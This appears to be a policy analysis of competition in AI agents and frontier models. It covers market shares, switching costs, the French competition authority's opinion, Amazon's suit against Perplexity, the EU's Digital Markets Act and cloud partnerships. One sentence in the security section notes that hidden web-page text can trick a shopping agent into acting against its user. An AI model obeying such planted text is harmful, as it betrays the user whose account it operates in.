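The best studies of the downsides of new digital rules concern privacy law, not competition law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to small firms as well as large ones. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

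Many of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in new apps is the more serious finding. Developers can rarely predict which app will succeed, and some of those that never appeared might have become popular. In the economists' model of the market, the law reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. That figure does not include the value of better privacy. The study also relies heavily on timing to link the changes to the law, so other events in the app store in 2018 could explain part of them.

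Large companies may cope with a law like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, better than small ones. Oxera's *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025) cites a study (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) in which websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors after the GDPR took effect, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Oxera, which has clients with an interest in AI regulation, treats this as a warning about early rules on AI. It does not mention that the study also found the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

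At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an abrupt order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. More people also began using tools that bypass such blocks.

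People often repeat the first result, but the two economists later reached a more mixed one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered over 36,000 programmers and measured quality as well as quantity. Just after the block, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The short ban therefore disrupted some people's work, but there is no good evidence that it halved Italian programmers' output for long.

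These studies show that a broad legal duty can discourage new products and that a sudden block can disrupt people who rely on a product. Neither result can be used to estimate the cost of a competition order such as the WhatsApp order, because that interim order binds one company rather than the millions of organisations covered by the GDPR, and it gave users back several assistants, whereas the Italian block took one away.

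Delayed launches are closer to the question, because some of them do involve competition rules.

| Product | First American launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy, including training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Interoperability under the Digital Markets Act |

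Apple said in June 2024 that the Act's interoperability duties might force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. Companies have an interest in blaming rules they dislike, but Apple let Mac owners in the EU use the same features in American English from October 2024, and the Act's duties did not cover the Mac's operating system. This suggests that the Act delayed the iPhone version, though it doesn't show that Apple had to wait, and part of the five-month delay may have come from adding European languages. Launch dates also don't measure how much Europeans lost, which depends on how useful the features were and whether people had good alternatives.

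### Restoring access or demanding something new

Apple and AOL responded to their rules in much the same way. A company that must make a new product work with its competitors' products can avoid the duty by not launching it. Users then have to wait for the product, and competitors gain no access. A duty to restore an earlier arrangement is harder to avoid, because the company would have to withdraw a service that people already use.

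Orders that restore or preserve something are also easier to write and check, as the WhatsApp order showed. The French order required Google to keep displaying articles as before, which it could do without much trouble, but it also imposed a new duty to negotiate a fair price, which led to years of dispute.

This is a good reason to expect an order like the one on WhatsApp to have fewer drawbacks than a rule that requires a new interface. But regulators can't rely on such orders alone, because they don't help if a platform was closed from the start. A regulator that wants competitors to be able to connect to a new kind of product will sometimes have to require new design and accept the risk of delay.

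A way out and an expiry date can at least limit how long a mistake lasts. The FCC's condition on AOL had both, and AOL was free of it after two and a half years. By contrast, the federal government began to control American airlines' fares and routes in 1938, when commercial flying was young, and Congress did not vote to end those controls until 1978. Oxera cites research that found lower fares and more efficient airlines afterwards. By the 1970s the controls were probably making passengers pay too much, though that does not prove they were wrong in 1938.

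## Are agent platforms close to tipping, and when should rules for them begin?

An agent platform is a service whose AI acts for the user across other firms' sites, apps and accounts, for example by answering email or ordering groceries. Consumer agents are now about as new as video messaging was when the FCC set its condition on AOL, and no company has gained control of the market yet. Three companies account for most use of AI assistants, from which many agents grew, but the largest has been losing share since at least the end of 2024. Agents could become much harder to leave than assistants, because a user who leaves has more to rebuild, and several of the companies that make them already control phones, browsers or messaging apps.

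### What people can use so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, according to Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many people rely on Muse and how many only tried it out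 of curiosity.

Colville fears that one or a few companies will come to dominate agents, charge merchants high commissions and favour their own partners. The article lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, many of which steer users towards other services from the same company. This is a good reason to worry about the new market's starting conditions. But six large companies releasing competing products within about half a year is also typical of a contestable market in its early days, and no one can tell from the launches alone which of the six will still matter in 2030.

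### What the 84% measures

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative in January 2026, received about 40 contributions and published its opinion on 17 July. Its most quoted figure is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84%, but sources differ on what that percentage measures. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) presents it both as control of the sector and as a share of use. The authority's press release, *AI agents*, calls it a share of the market, and the English summary, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), calls it a share of the "global market".

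The full text, Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), took the figure from a news article about May 2026 data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) explains that Sensor Tower measures shares of the monthly users of AI assistants. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4%, which leaves roughly 38% for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together.

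The 84% is therefore a worldwide figure for chatbots. It doesn't measure the French market, revenue, purchases or the number of tasks agents carry out, and it predates most consumer agents. Assistants inside other products are also hard to count. Bursa's *Google loses absolute supremacy* warns against directly comparing Meta AI's audience with those of independent assistants, because people reach it through Meta's existing apps.

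Changes in the shares are more informative than the total. ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog. It fell another 6.4 points in the next five months, slightly faster than before. When the FCC lifted its condition on AOL, it reasoned that the largest company in a tipping market should be gaining share. By that test, the market for assistants is not tipping to OpenAI.

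The market could still tip to another company. Google said that Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users in May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier. Webull's *AI is profoundly reshaping the user experience, business model, and digital ecosystem*, which also relays Sensor Tower data, attributes much of Gemini's growth to its place in Android and Google's other services. Some of what looks like healthy competition for OpenAI may therefore be Google extending the reach of its established platforms.

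Claude's growth is better evidence that users can move, because Anthropic has no phone operating system or social network. Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%. In March 2026, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War, people removed the ChatGPT app at about twice the usual rate, and many of them seem to have gone to Claude. But this was an unusual political dispute, and most of these people were leaving a chatbot. Someone whose agent also handled bills and appointments might have stayed despite being just as annoyed.

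### How an agent could become hard to leave

Memory is the first thing that ties users to an agent. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and a user's standing instructions can give answers that suit the user better, and a new one has to learn all this again. Memory also discourages multi-homing, because a user who divides tasks between two agents gives each only part of this information.

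An agent that organises someone's week needs access to email, a calendar, documents and perhaps a payment card. The user grants these permissions one by one, corrects the agent's mistakes and explains preferences. The Autorité de la concurrence expects this work to make switching to another agent harder, increasingly so as the agent learns. Businesses that switch also have to retrain staff, obtain new security approvals and sometimes wait for multi-year contracts to end.

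The company that makes a phone's operating system decides how much an agent can do on it. Companies told the authority that built-in agents get privileges, such as being activated by a spoken keyword and having wider access to sensors and notifications. A rival agent could use an equally good AI model and still be clumsier to use, because the user has to open an app and copy information between apps.

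Merchants give agents an indirect network effect. Agents don't seem to have direct network effects, since nobody benefits immediately when a friend starts using ChatGPT. A shop with only a few engineers will probably connect first to the agent that brings the most customers. Each connection makes that agent more useful, which attracts more users and then more shops. Spotify and Booking.com already offer small apps inside ChatGPT. Advertising could work the same way, with a larger audience attracting advertisers whose money pays for a better free service.

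Memory and permissions make a small agent as hard to leave as a large one, so by themselves they mostly keep market shares where they are. Merchants' connections, by contrast, favour agents that are already large, so they could tip the market.

The earlier worked example shows how the two forces combine. A rival's product was 3 points better, and a network effect of b = 2 was too weak to protect the leader. If leaving now costs each user c points, users stay when they expect the leader's share, s, to satisfy

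s > 1/2 + (3 − c)/(2b).

Suppose reconnecting accounts adds 1 point to c and each month of memory adds a quarter of a point. After eight months c is 3, and the leader keeps its users if they expect it to have more than half the market. After 16 months c is 5, and they stay if they expect it to have any share at all. If users could take the memory with them, c would fall back to 1, the threshold would rise to 100%, and the better rival would win again. The numbers are invented, and in practice old memories probably add less and less. But the example shows that even a weak network effect can protect a leader once users have invested enough in their set-up, and that this may take only months.

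### What keeps users and merchants mobile

Many people use several assistants, which the Autorité de la concurrence attributes to free versions and to specialised products that do some jobs better. Its evidence concerns assistants more than agents and comes largely from companies that answered its consultation, some of which have an interest in describing the market as open. Two agents at the price of Dots would cost $40 a month, so using several may become less common as people move from free chatbots to paid agents.

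Some companies help new users bring over what their old assistant remembers about them. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that provides a ready-made request for the user to paste into the old assistant, which replies with what it knows. The user then copies the reply into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France about two months later. Companies that want to win customers evidently have a reason to build such tools even if no regulator orders them to. But the old provider can instruct its assistant to refuse the request, and copying memory once doesn't help people who want to keep two agents up to date.

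Open protocols, which are shared technical rules that anyone may use, also make it easier for merchants to work with several agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside data, apps and services. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have launched a protocol for shopping, and Google has developed another with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart and others. Shopify and Etsy also work with OpenAI, which suggests that merchants can multi-home too. A shop that supports a common protocol doesn't have to negotiate a separate connection with every agent, so small agents can reach it as well.

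The protocols have weaknesses. No single one has become standard, MCP still changes often, and many of the companies consulted worried that a dominant firm might gain control of a protocol and set its terms for everyone. Open code does not prevent this if one company decides what goes into the next version.

Merchants don't depend on agents much yet. AI agents sent French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic at the time of the opinion, though the authority reports that this could reach 20 to 25% by 2030. Agents could not yet complete purchases for shoppers in France. In a French survey the authority cites, 57% said that wanting to keep full control was an obstacle to letting an agent buy for them, and 46% cited payment security.

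The authority concluded that newcomers still had an opportunity in shopping by agent, because no company had a strong enough position to shut them out. That seems right for agents in general, and ChatGPT's falling share supports it. It is harder to say how long the opportunity will last. Google and Meta already have billions of users, whereas early search engines and social networks started with none. The market for agents could therefore close faster than search did, and the figures for assistants might not show it in time.

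### Amazon against Perplexity

An agent is only useful if other companies let it use their sites. Perplexity, a start-up known for AI search, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

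Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a temporary order while the two sides argued the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Perplexity's access probably unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, whether or not the account holders had. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later.

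On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how this law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that when a user tells the assistant to do something on Amazon, the user is accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

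The ruling gives agents only limited help. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claim and that the balance of harm and the public interest favoured Perplexity. However, they were deciding only on a temporary order, and they limited their ruling to the facts before them and left other kinds of liability open, according to Retail Insight Network. Most importantly, finding that Perplexity probably did not break an anti-hacking law doesn't oblige Amazon to admit Perplexity's assistant. Amazon may still try to detect and block it, and a competition authority that wanted to prevent this would need a separate legal basis.

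### Security reasons, and the reply to them

Amazon argued that undisclosed agents created privacy risks and made shopping on its site worse, and that it could monitor only agents that identified themselves. The concern is serious because an agent works inside the user's account, where it can see addresses and past orders and can spend money. Hidden text on a web page can also trick an agent into doing something its user never asked for. Companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that nobody has properly solved how to pass permissions from a person to an agent and then on to other systems, which is especially risky with email, databases and files. When an agent buys something days after its user agreed, the merchant also needs to know that the permission still holds.

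Perplexity replied that Amazon mainly wanted to protect its advertising income, since shopping agents do not look at advertisements. In its appeal, it added that users had authorised the access and that Amazon had shown no harm after eight months, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity’s agents can still shop on Amazon’s marketplaces* (2026). Eight months without proven harm is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if tens of millions of people used such agents and criminals started to target them. Perplexity's point about Amazon's motives is stronger, because Amazon has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, and has also blocked agents from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

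A shop can't investigate fraud by agents if it doesn't know which visitors are agents, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to exclude. Requiring agents to identify themselves therefore makes most sense together with a limit on blocking them. A large platform could publish its security requirements, apply them to its own agent too, and admit any other agent that meets them. It could still suspend an agent immediately after a security incident, but would have to justify the suspension afterwards. Visa introduced a protocol in November 2025 that separates legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, so some of the technology already exists.

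### Opening the phone

The European Commission's July 2026 decision on opening Android to rival assistants takes a similar approach. Under the interoperability duty in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Google may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. This puts the burden on the company that wants to restrict access, which is reasonable for Android because a French survey cited by the Autorité de la concurrence found that more than seven in ten smartphone owners use it.

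In April the Commission also proposed letting AI chatbots receive the search data that Google must share with other search engines. This data could help small agents find current information, but the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests it may improve a rival less than regulators hope.

Phone companies sometimes open their phones to other companies' AI services without being ordered to. Perplexity reached a deal with Samsung that lets users call its assistant by saying "Hey Plex", and there were reports in March 2026 that Apple planned to let more AI services work with Siri. Such access depends on what suits the phone company. In a 2025 American lawsuit, xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of agreeing to make ChatGPT the only AI assistant built into the iPhone.

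### What the French authority recommended

The Autorité de la concurrence did not ask for a new law on agents. Its six recommendations were:

1. Apply existing law fully, and use guidance or other non-binding measures first if an innovation needs something specific. Any new legislation should come from the EU.
2. Watch large technology companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent developers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and how agents rank what they recommend.
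3. Keep the channels through which agents and models reach customers open to all, including the cloud companies' marketplaces for AI models.
4. Help users to compare agents, and coordinate the authorities responsible for competition, consumers and other matters.
5. Encourage companies to let agents connect with one another's services, and to let users move without losing much information or functionality.
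6. Develop the standards for shopping by agent openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

This advice is cautious, and its fifth and sixth points rely heavily on companies doing voluntarily what the largest of them may later have reason to avoid. The authority explained that most of those it consulted wanted a stable legal framework and that new rules would take too long to write. It also cited the Italian and European orders on WhatsApp as proof that existing powers can work quickly. They can when an established platform withdraws access, but they would not oblige a young agent company to offer portable memory or an open interface.

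Caution is easier to defend while ChatGPT is losing share and agents bring shops little traffic. But the opinion would have been more useful if it had specified what should end the caution. Without a trigger, an authority can keep monitoring until the position it feared is entrenched.

### When each kind of rule should begin

The proposed rules for agents don't all become urgent at the same time. The table suggests when each should start and end. The triggers are proposals based on the evidence above, and no authority has adopted them.

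| Rule | Does delay make it more costly? | What could trigger it | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve access that rivals already have | Yes, within months | A large platform with its own agent announces that it will exclude rivals or charge them | With the final decision, or after a fixed period |
| Let users move their data | Yes, steadily, as memory builds up | An agent passes 45 million monthly users in the EU, or its provider blocks exports | When a common standard works without the rule |
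| Make established phone systems work with rival agents | Yes | The system reserves important functions for its own agent | When the system is no longer a gatekeeper |
| Make new agent platforms work with rivals | Somewhat, but acting early may fix the wrong design | One agent brings merchants 10% of their online orders and its provider rejects open protocols | After five years, or earlier if its position weakens |
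| Ban self-preference | Less at first, more once automatic reordering is common | The same 10% share, and tests that show unexplained favouritism | At a review every three years |

**Preserving access** is the most urgent rule because small agent companies may close before a case ends. It is also the easiest to start on time, since platforms normally have to warn partners before ending their access. Interim measures can already preserve access, but only against a company that is probably dominant. An end date, or an exemption for new interfaces clearly labeled as trials, would make platforms less wary of opening their next interface. The rule would not have helped Perplexity, because Amazon had never given Perplexity's assistant access.

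Data portability rules should also come early, mainly because portability is easy to provide. Anthropic and Google have shown that users can move much of an assistant's memory with a simple request, so at first a rule would only have to stop providers from blocking such requests. An authority could check this in an afternoon by typing the request into each large agent. The DMA's threshold of 45 million users would exempt small companies. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had passed that number in the EU. A later version of the rule could require continuous transfer, so that people could keep two agents up to date.

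Delay would hurt users more than the companies. Each month an agent stores more memory, which users would lose by leaving if they had no way to export it. If regulators act early and the market would have stayed competitive anyway, the rule would do little harm as long as exports are reasonably secure. A file containing everything an agent has stored about someone would attract thieves, so the provider should check the user's identity before releasing it. Portability still wouldn't transfer permissions or merchants' connections, which users would have to grant again.

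**Interoperability** rules should start earlier for Android and iOS than for new agent platforms. Android and iOS have been established for well over a decade, so the Commission doesn't have to predict which agent will win before it opens them. Google's deadline of August 2027 shows how long the engineering can take, which is a reason to begin early. The protocols of new agent platforms are still changing, and a regulator that picked one in 2026 might force everybody to keep an inferior design. It might also delay products, as happened with AOL's video messaging and probably with Apple's AI features in Europe.

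Setting the trigger at a 10% share of online orders for one agent is a matter of judgement, but it has some logic. That is well above the share of traffic that all agents together now bring to French shops, and below the 20 to 25% they may bring by 2030. Losing an agent with that share would also hurt a merchant. Authorities would need to start collecting figures on orders soon, because they can't tell from shares of monthly users when an agent has reached the trigger.

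The FCC's condition on AOL, which had a five-year limit and allowed an early exit, is a useful model for how such a rule should end. AOL had to show four months without dominance, but that would be too short for a market with seasonal shopping, so a full year would be safer for agents. The burden of proof could also be lighter than the "clear and convincing" evidence AOL needed.

**A ban on self-preference** can usually wait longest. If an agent with many competitors recommends its owner's music service, dissatisfied users can leave, and the combination may even be convenient. The rule is also hard to write. A search engine shows a page of links, but an agent may show three products or buy one, so somebody has to decide what a neutral choice would have been.

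Waiting too long is risky because agents can reorder products automatically, and the Autorité de la concurrence warned that a biased first choice could then persist through every renewal. A less burdensome first step would be to make large agents disclose paid placements and record why they chose a product. If tests later revealed a problem, the authority would have evidence from before the ban.

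Outsiders can run such tests. The French authority put shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the sites they used. For questions about discovering products, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87% of the time. OpenAI has had a data agreement with Reddit since 2024, so an authority might want to ask why. The figure does not prove favouritism, since Reddit is full of product discussions and people often look there when they search the web themselves. But if authorities repeated the test every few months, they could see whether agents were using their owners' services and partners more often.

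### A lighter regime that already exists

Under Article 17(4) of the DMA, the European Commission can already designate a company as a gatekeeper before it has an entrenched and durable position, if it will foreseeably have one in the near future. The company must still meet the other two conditions for gatekeepers, which concern its impact and its importance as a gateway.

Such a company gets only a selection of the normal duties. The Commission may choose one or more from a short list, and only those that are appropriate and necessary to stop the company from becoming entrenched "by unfair means". The list includes these duties, which would matter most for agents:

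- let merchants offer better prices or terms elsewhere
- let merchants deal directly with customers they found through the platform
- give other companies access to the phone or assistant functions that the platform's own services use
- let users move their data, with continuous and real-time access
- give business users the data that their own activity generates
- avoid disproportionate conditions for ending the service

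The list omits the DMA's ban on favouring one's own services in rankings and its duty to offer choice screens. The drafters therefore drew a similar line to the one in the table, allowing portability and access rules early but leaving self-preference rules for established gatekeepers. Article 17(4) is less cautious than the table about interoperability, but the Commission can leave that duty out if the technology is still changing too much.

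Fitting agents into a legal category should not be a great obstacle. The DMA covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that handles requests and on that basis "provides access to other services" or controls devices. That describes an agent quite well. As of July 2026, however, the Commission had not designated any AI service as a core platform service, the kind to which the DMA's duties apply. It had said in April that it would pay particular attention to whether to designate some AI services, such as virtual assistants.

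Article 17(4) could make the DMA's duties apply to an agent platform more than a year earlier. If a platform first passes the DMA's user thresholds in 2026, the usual presumption, which requires three financial years above them, would apply from the beginning of 2029. After notification, designation and the compliance period, the duties would take effect in late 2029. If the Commission instead opened a market investigation in January 2027 and met its 12-month target, the company would have to comply by the middle of 2028. However, the Commission may miss that target, and the company could go to court.

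The difficult part for the Commission would be showing that a particular company will foreseeably become entrenched, which is close to the prediction that the FCC got wrong about AOL. The Commission would struggle to show this for OpenAI while ChatGPT's share is falling. The case might be easier against an agent that gained users quickly because its owner had built it into a phone operating system or messaging app, but in that case the Commission could often act against the older platform instead.

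The duties under Article 17(4) also have no automatic end. The Commission must review a designation at least every three years, but the duties continue unless it changes or withdraws them. For a position that does not exist yet, it would be better for the duties to lapse after three years unless the Commission could show that the danger remained.

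## Is the market for frontier models close to tipping, and when should rules on their distribution begin?

AI assistants and agents run on frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. The market for these models does not look close to tipping. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equally capable, and many businesses were using cheaper models that anyone can download. Distribution is a greater concern, because Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon control many of the phones, browsers and data centres through which models reach users. In 2025 an American court restricted how Google may use its control over distribution. The ruling came many years too late to keep search competitive, but it came early in the development of the AI market.

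### How models reach users

Developers sell other businesses access to their models mainly through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model over the internet. The customer pays according to how much text the model handles. The model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can raise the price, cut off a customer or retire the model.

Cloud companies run marketplaces that list models from several developers. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon or Microsoft can add a model through that company's marketplace without finding a new supplier. The cloud company chooses which models to list and may sell its own alongside them.

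Consumers mostly use models inside apps, and a phone or browser may come with such an app already installed. The remedies opinion in the American search case, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), lists several distribution deals. Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote its AI products, and OpenAI had partnered with Apple and T-Mobile. Some placements are much better than others. Motorola agreed to install Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users could not open it with a spoken phrase.

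Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't take it back. But the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority warns that commercial developers usually publish only their smaller models, and that they may forbid customers to build competing products or stop publishing new versions once enough people depend on the old ones.

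A developer can also restrict a model to selected organisations or keep it for its own staff, usually arguing that general release would be dangerous.

### Changes of leader

In its May 2025 guide to tipping, the Danish authority applied its eleven factors to the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. It found clear potential risks of tipping but could not tell how large they were. It was most concerned about data and ecosystems of connected services. It was unsure about network effects, because people don't need their friends to use the same model, but developers might gather around one model and build compatible tools for it.

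At that time OpenAI was far ahead with consumers. It put its own share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024, with Gemini at 7% and Claude at 3%. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was handling 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. By May 2026 ChatGPT's worldwide share had fallen to 46% of monthly users. That figure uses a different measure, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but OpenAI's early lead did not tip the market in its favour.

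The leading models are also close in quality. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Within about a week, OpenAI's next model had roughly matched that record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equalled about four months of progress. Customers have little reason to treat such a lead as permanent.

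However, public scores may hide a larger lead. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than those they sold. If one company's unreleased model were much better than the other's, outsiders might not find out until the leader's products suddenly improved.

### Prices, entry and switching

Many customers don't need the best model. Meta released a strong new model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and soon added a cheap one, Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* that Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. Muse Ember scored 36 on the firm's index, against 44 for Muse Wonder and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that only needs to sort customer emails might accept the lower score. Meta's return also shows that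 a rich company can enter the market, though not that it can catch up with the leaders quickly.

Models with downloadable weights put further pressure on prices. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that have adopted them, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The two committee chairs behind the report found that companies liked the low cost and the freedom to customise, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

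If they are right, switching gets harder once a business has built a model into its products. The Danish authority expected the same. Consumers could easily try another assistant, but a company might have to rewrite and retest its software. Businesses can avoid some of this work by designing their systems to support several models from the start.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That may be sensible for security, but it would remove some of American developers' cheapest competitors in those markets. An authority that relies on open models to keep prices down should therefore check how many of its country's businesses are still allowed to use them.

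In January 2025 Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's senior competition official, saw no gatekeeper in AI models because hundreds of companies were competing. That was a fair description of the whole market, but most of those companies were far from the frontier. The Danish authority's guide also cites a rise in new models on the sharing site Hugging Face, from fewer than 5,000 in April 2022 to almost 25,000 in March 2024. Many such models are small variations on other people's work, so their number is a poor measure of how many companies could replace OpenAI or Anthropic.

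### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the cost is similar whether the model has a million users or a billion. This gives large developers an advantage. But each answer also uses computing power, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $5 billion a year and serving each user costs $40. A developer with 500 million users then spends $50 per user, and one with 100 million spends $90. If serving users cost nothing, the figures would be $10 and $50. Serving costs therefore reduce the smaller developer's cost per user from five times the leader's to less than twice. The smaller developer can still lose, but a better or more specialised product might make up the difference.

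Access to the machines may matter more than their price. The French authority, cited in the Danish guide, considered cloud services the only way to get enough computing power for training, unless a company has large data centres of its own. Shortages make this dependence worse. By December 2026, supply agreements and other firm AI orders took up about half of available memory-chip capacity, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A new developer with plenty of money may still have to wait behind companies that ordered earlier.

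The risk of one model winning on quality or data looks smaller than it did at the time of the Danish assessment, but the risk from ecosystems and scarce computing power looks no smaller. These both give an advantage to companies that were already large before ChatGPT appeared.

### What the cloud partnerships contain

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed official account of how cloud companies finance AI developers. It covers three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

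The investors received large stakes and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also got a say in the developer's decisions and exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers got money and discounted computing power, but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Staff called this "circular spending". It reduces the investor's risk, since much of the money comes back as sales, and leaves the developer with less to spend elsewhere.

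The partners also shared technology. A cloud company could gain access to a developer's intellectual property and financial results, even while building a competing model. Some agreements let engineers work inside the other company, and there were joint plans to design the cloud company's chips to suit the developer's models. FTC staff identified three dangers to watch:

- cloud companies might limit computing power for their partners' competitors
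- contracts and technical differences might make it hard for a developer to change clouds
- cloud companies might use confidential information to improve their own products

These were possible effects, and staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had documents from only five companies, running to September 2024. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, went further in its press release, saying such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of important inputs. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

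Britain's CMA counted at least 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia by April 2024. It thought these partnerships could help competition by giving small developers access to computing power, but said it would watch for investors using partnerships to neutralise future rivals.

The CMA also examined several of the deals individually, but most fell outside merger law, so it did not decide whether they would harm competition. It found that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. Google had not acquired enough influence over Anthropic for their deal to count as a merger, and Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify. Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, did count as a merger, but the CMA cleared it because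 Inflection was a weak competitor. Only the Inflection decision was an approval, though people sometimes describe the others that way too.

Some of the ties have since loosened without an order from either authority. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft announced an investment in Anthropic, and Claude became available through all three of the largest cloud companies. Successful developers could evidently bargain for more freedom, but a small developer with only one willing investor may not be able to.

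### Google's search judgment and Gemini

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google over its exclusive search deals in August 2024. No witness at that trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. When the hearing on remedies began in 2025, the first witness talked almost entirely about chatbots, and much of the dispute was about how to stop Google from repeating its success in search with AI.

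Mehta issued the main opinion on 2 September 2025. The binding terms followed on 5 December, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). For devices sold in the United States, Google must follow these rules on distribution:

- It may not license its app store or any other app on the condition that a phone maker also takes Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or an AI product such as Gemini.
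- It may not make payments or licences depend on a phone maker or mobile carrier rejecting a competing search engine, browser or AI product.
- It may not make payment for one placement depend on another. A phone maker can therefore take Google's money for Search and give the assistant button to ChatGPT.
- Every paid placement deal must end within a year.
- Apple and browser makers must be free to promote competitors, and Google may not make payment for one default setting depend on another setting or device.

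Google must also help qualifying competitors to build better search services:

- It must give them one copy of certain data about the web pages in its search index, such as their addresses, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam. The competitors still have to collect the pages themselves.
- At least twice, it must share data on what people searched for and how they used the results.
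- It must supply search results and search advertisements for five years. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit then falls, so that competitors have to develop their own technology.

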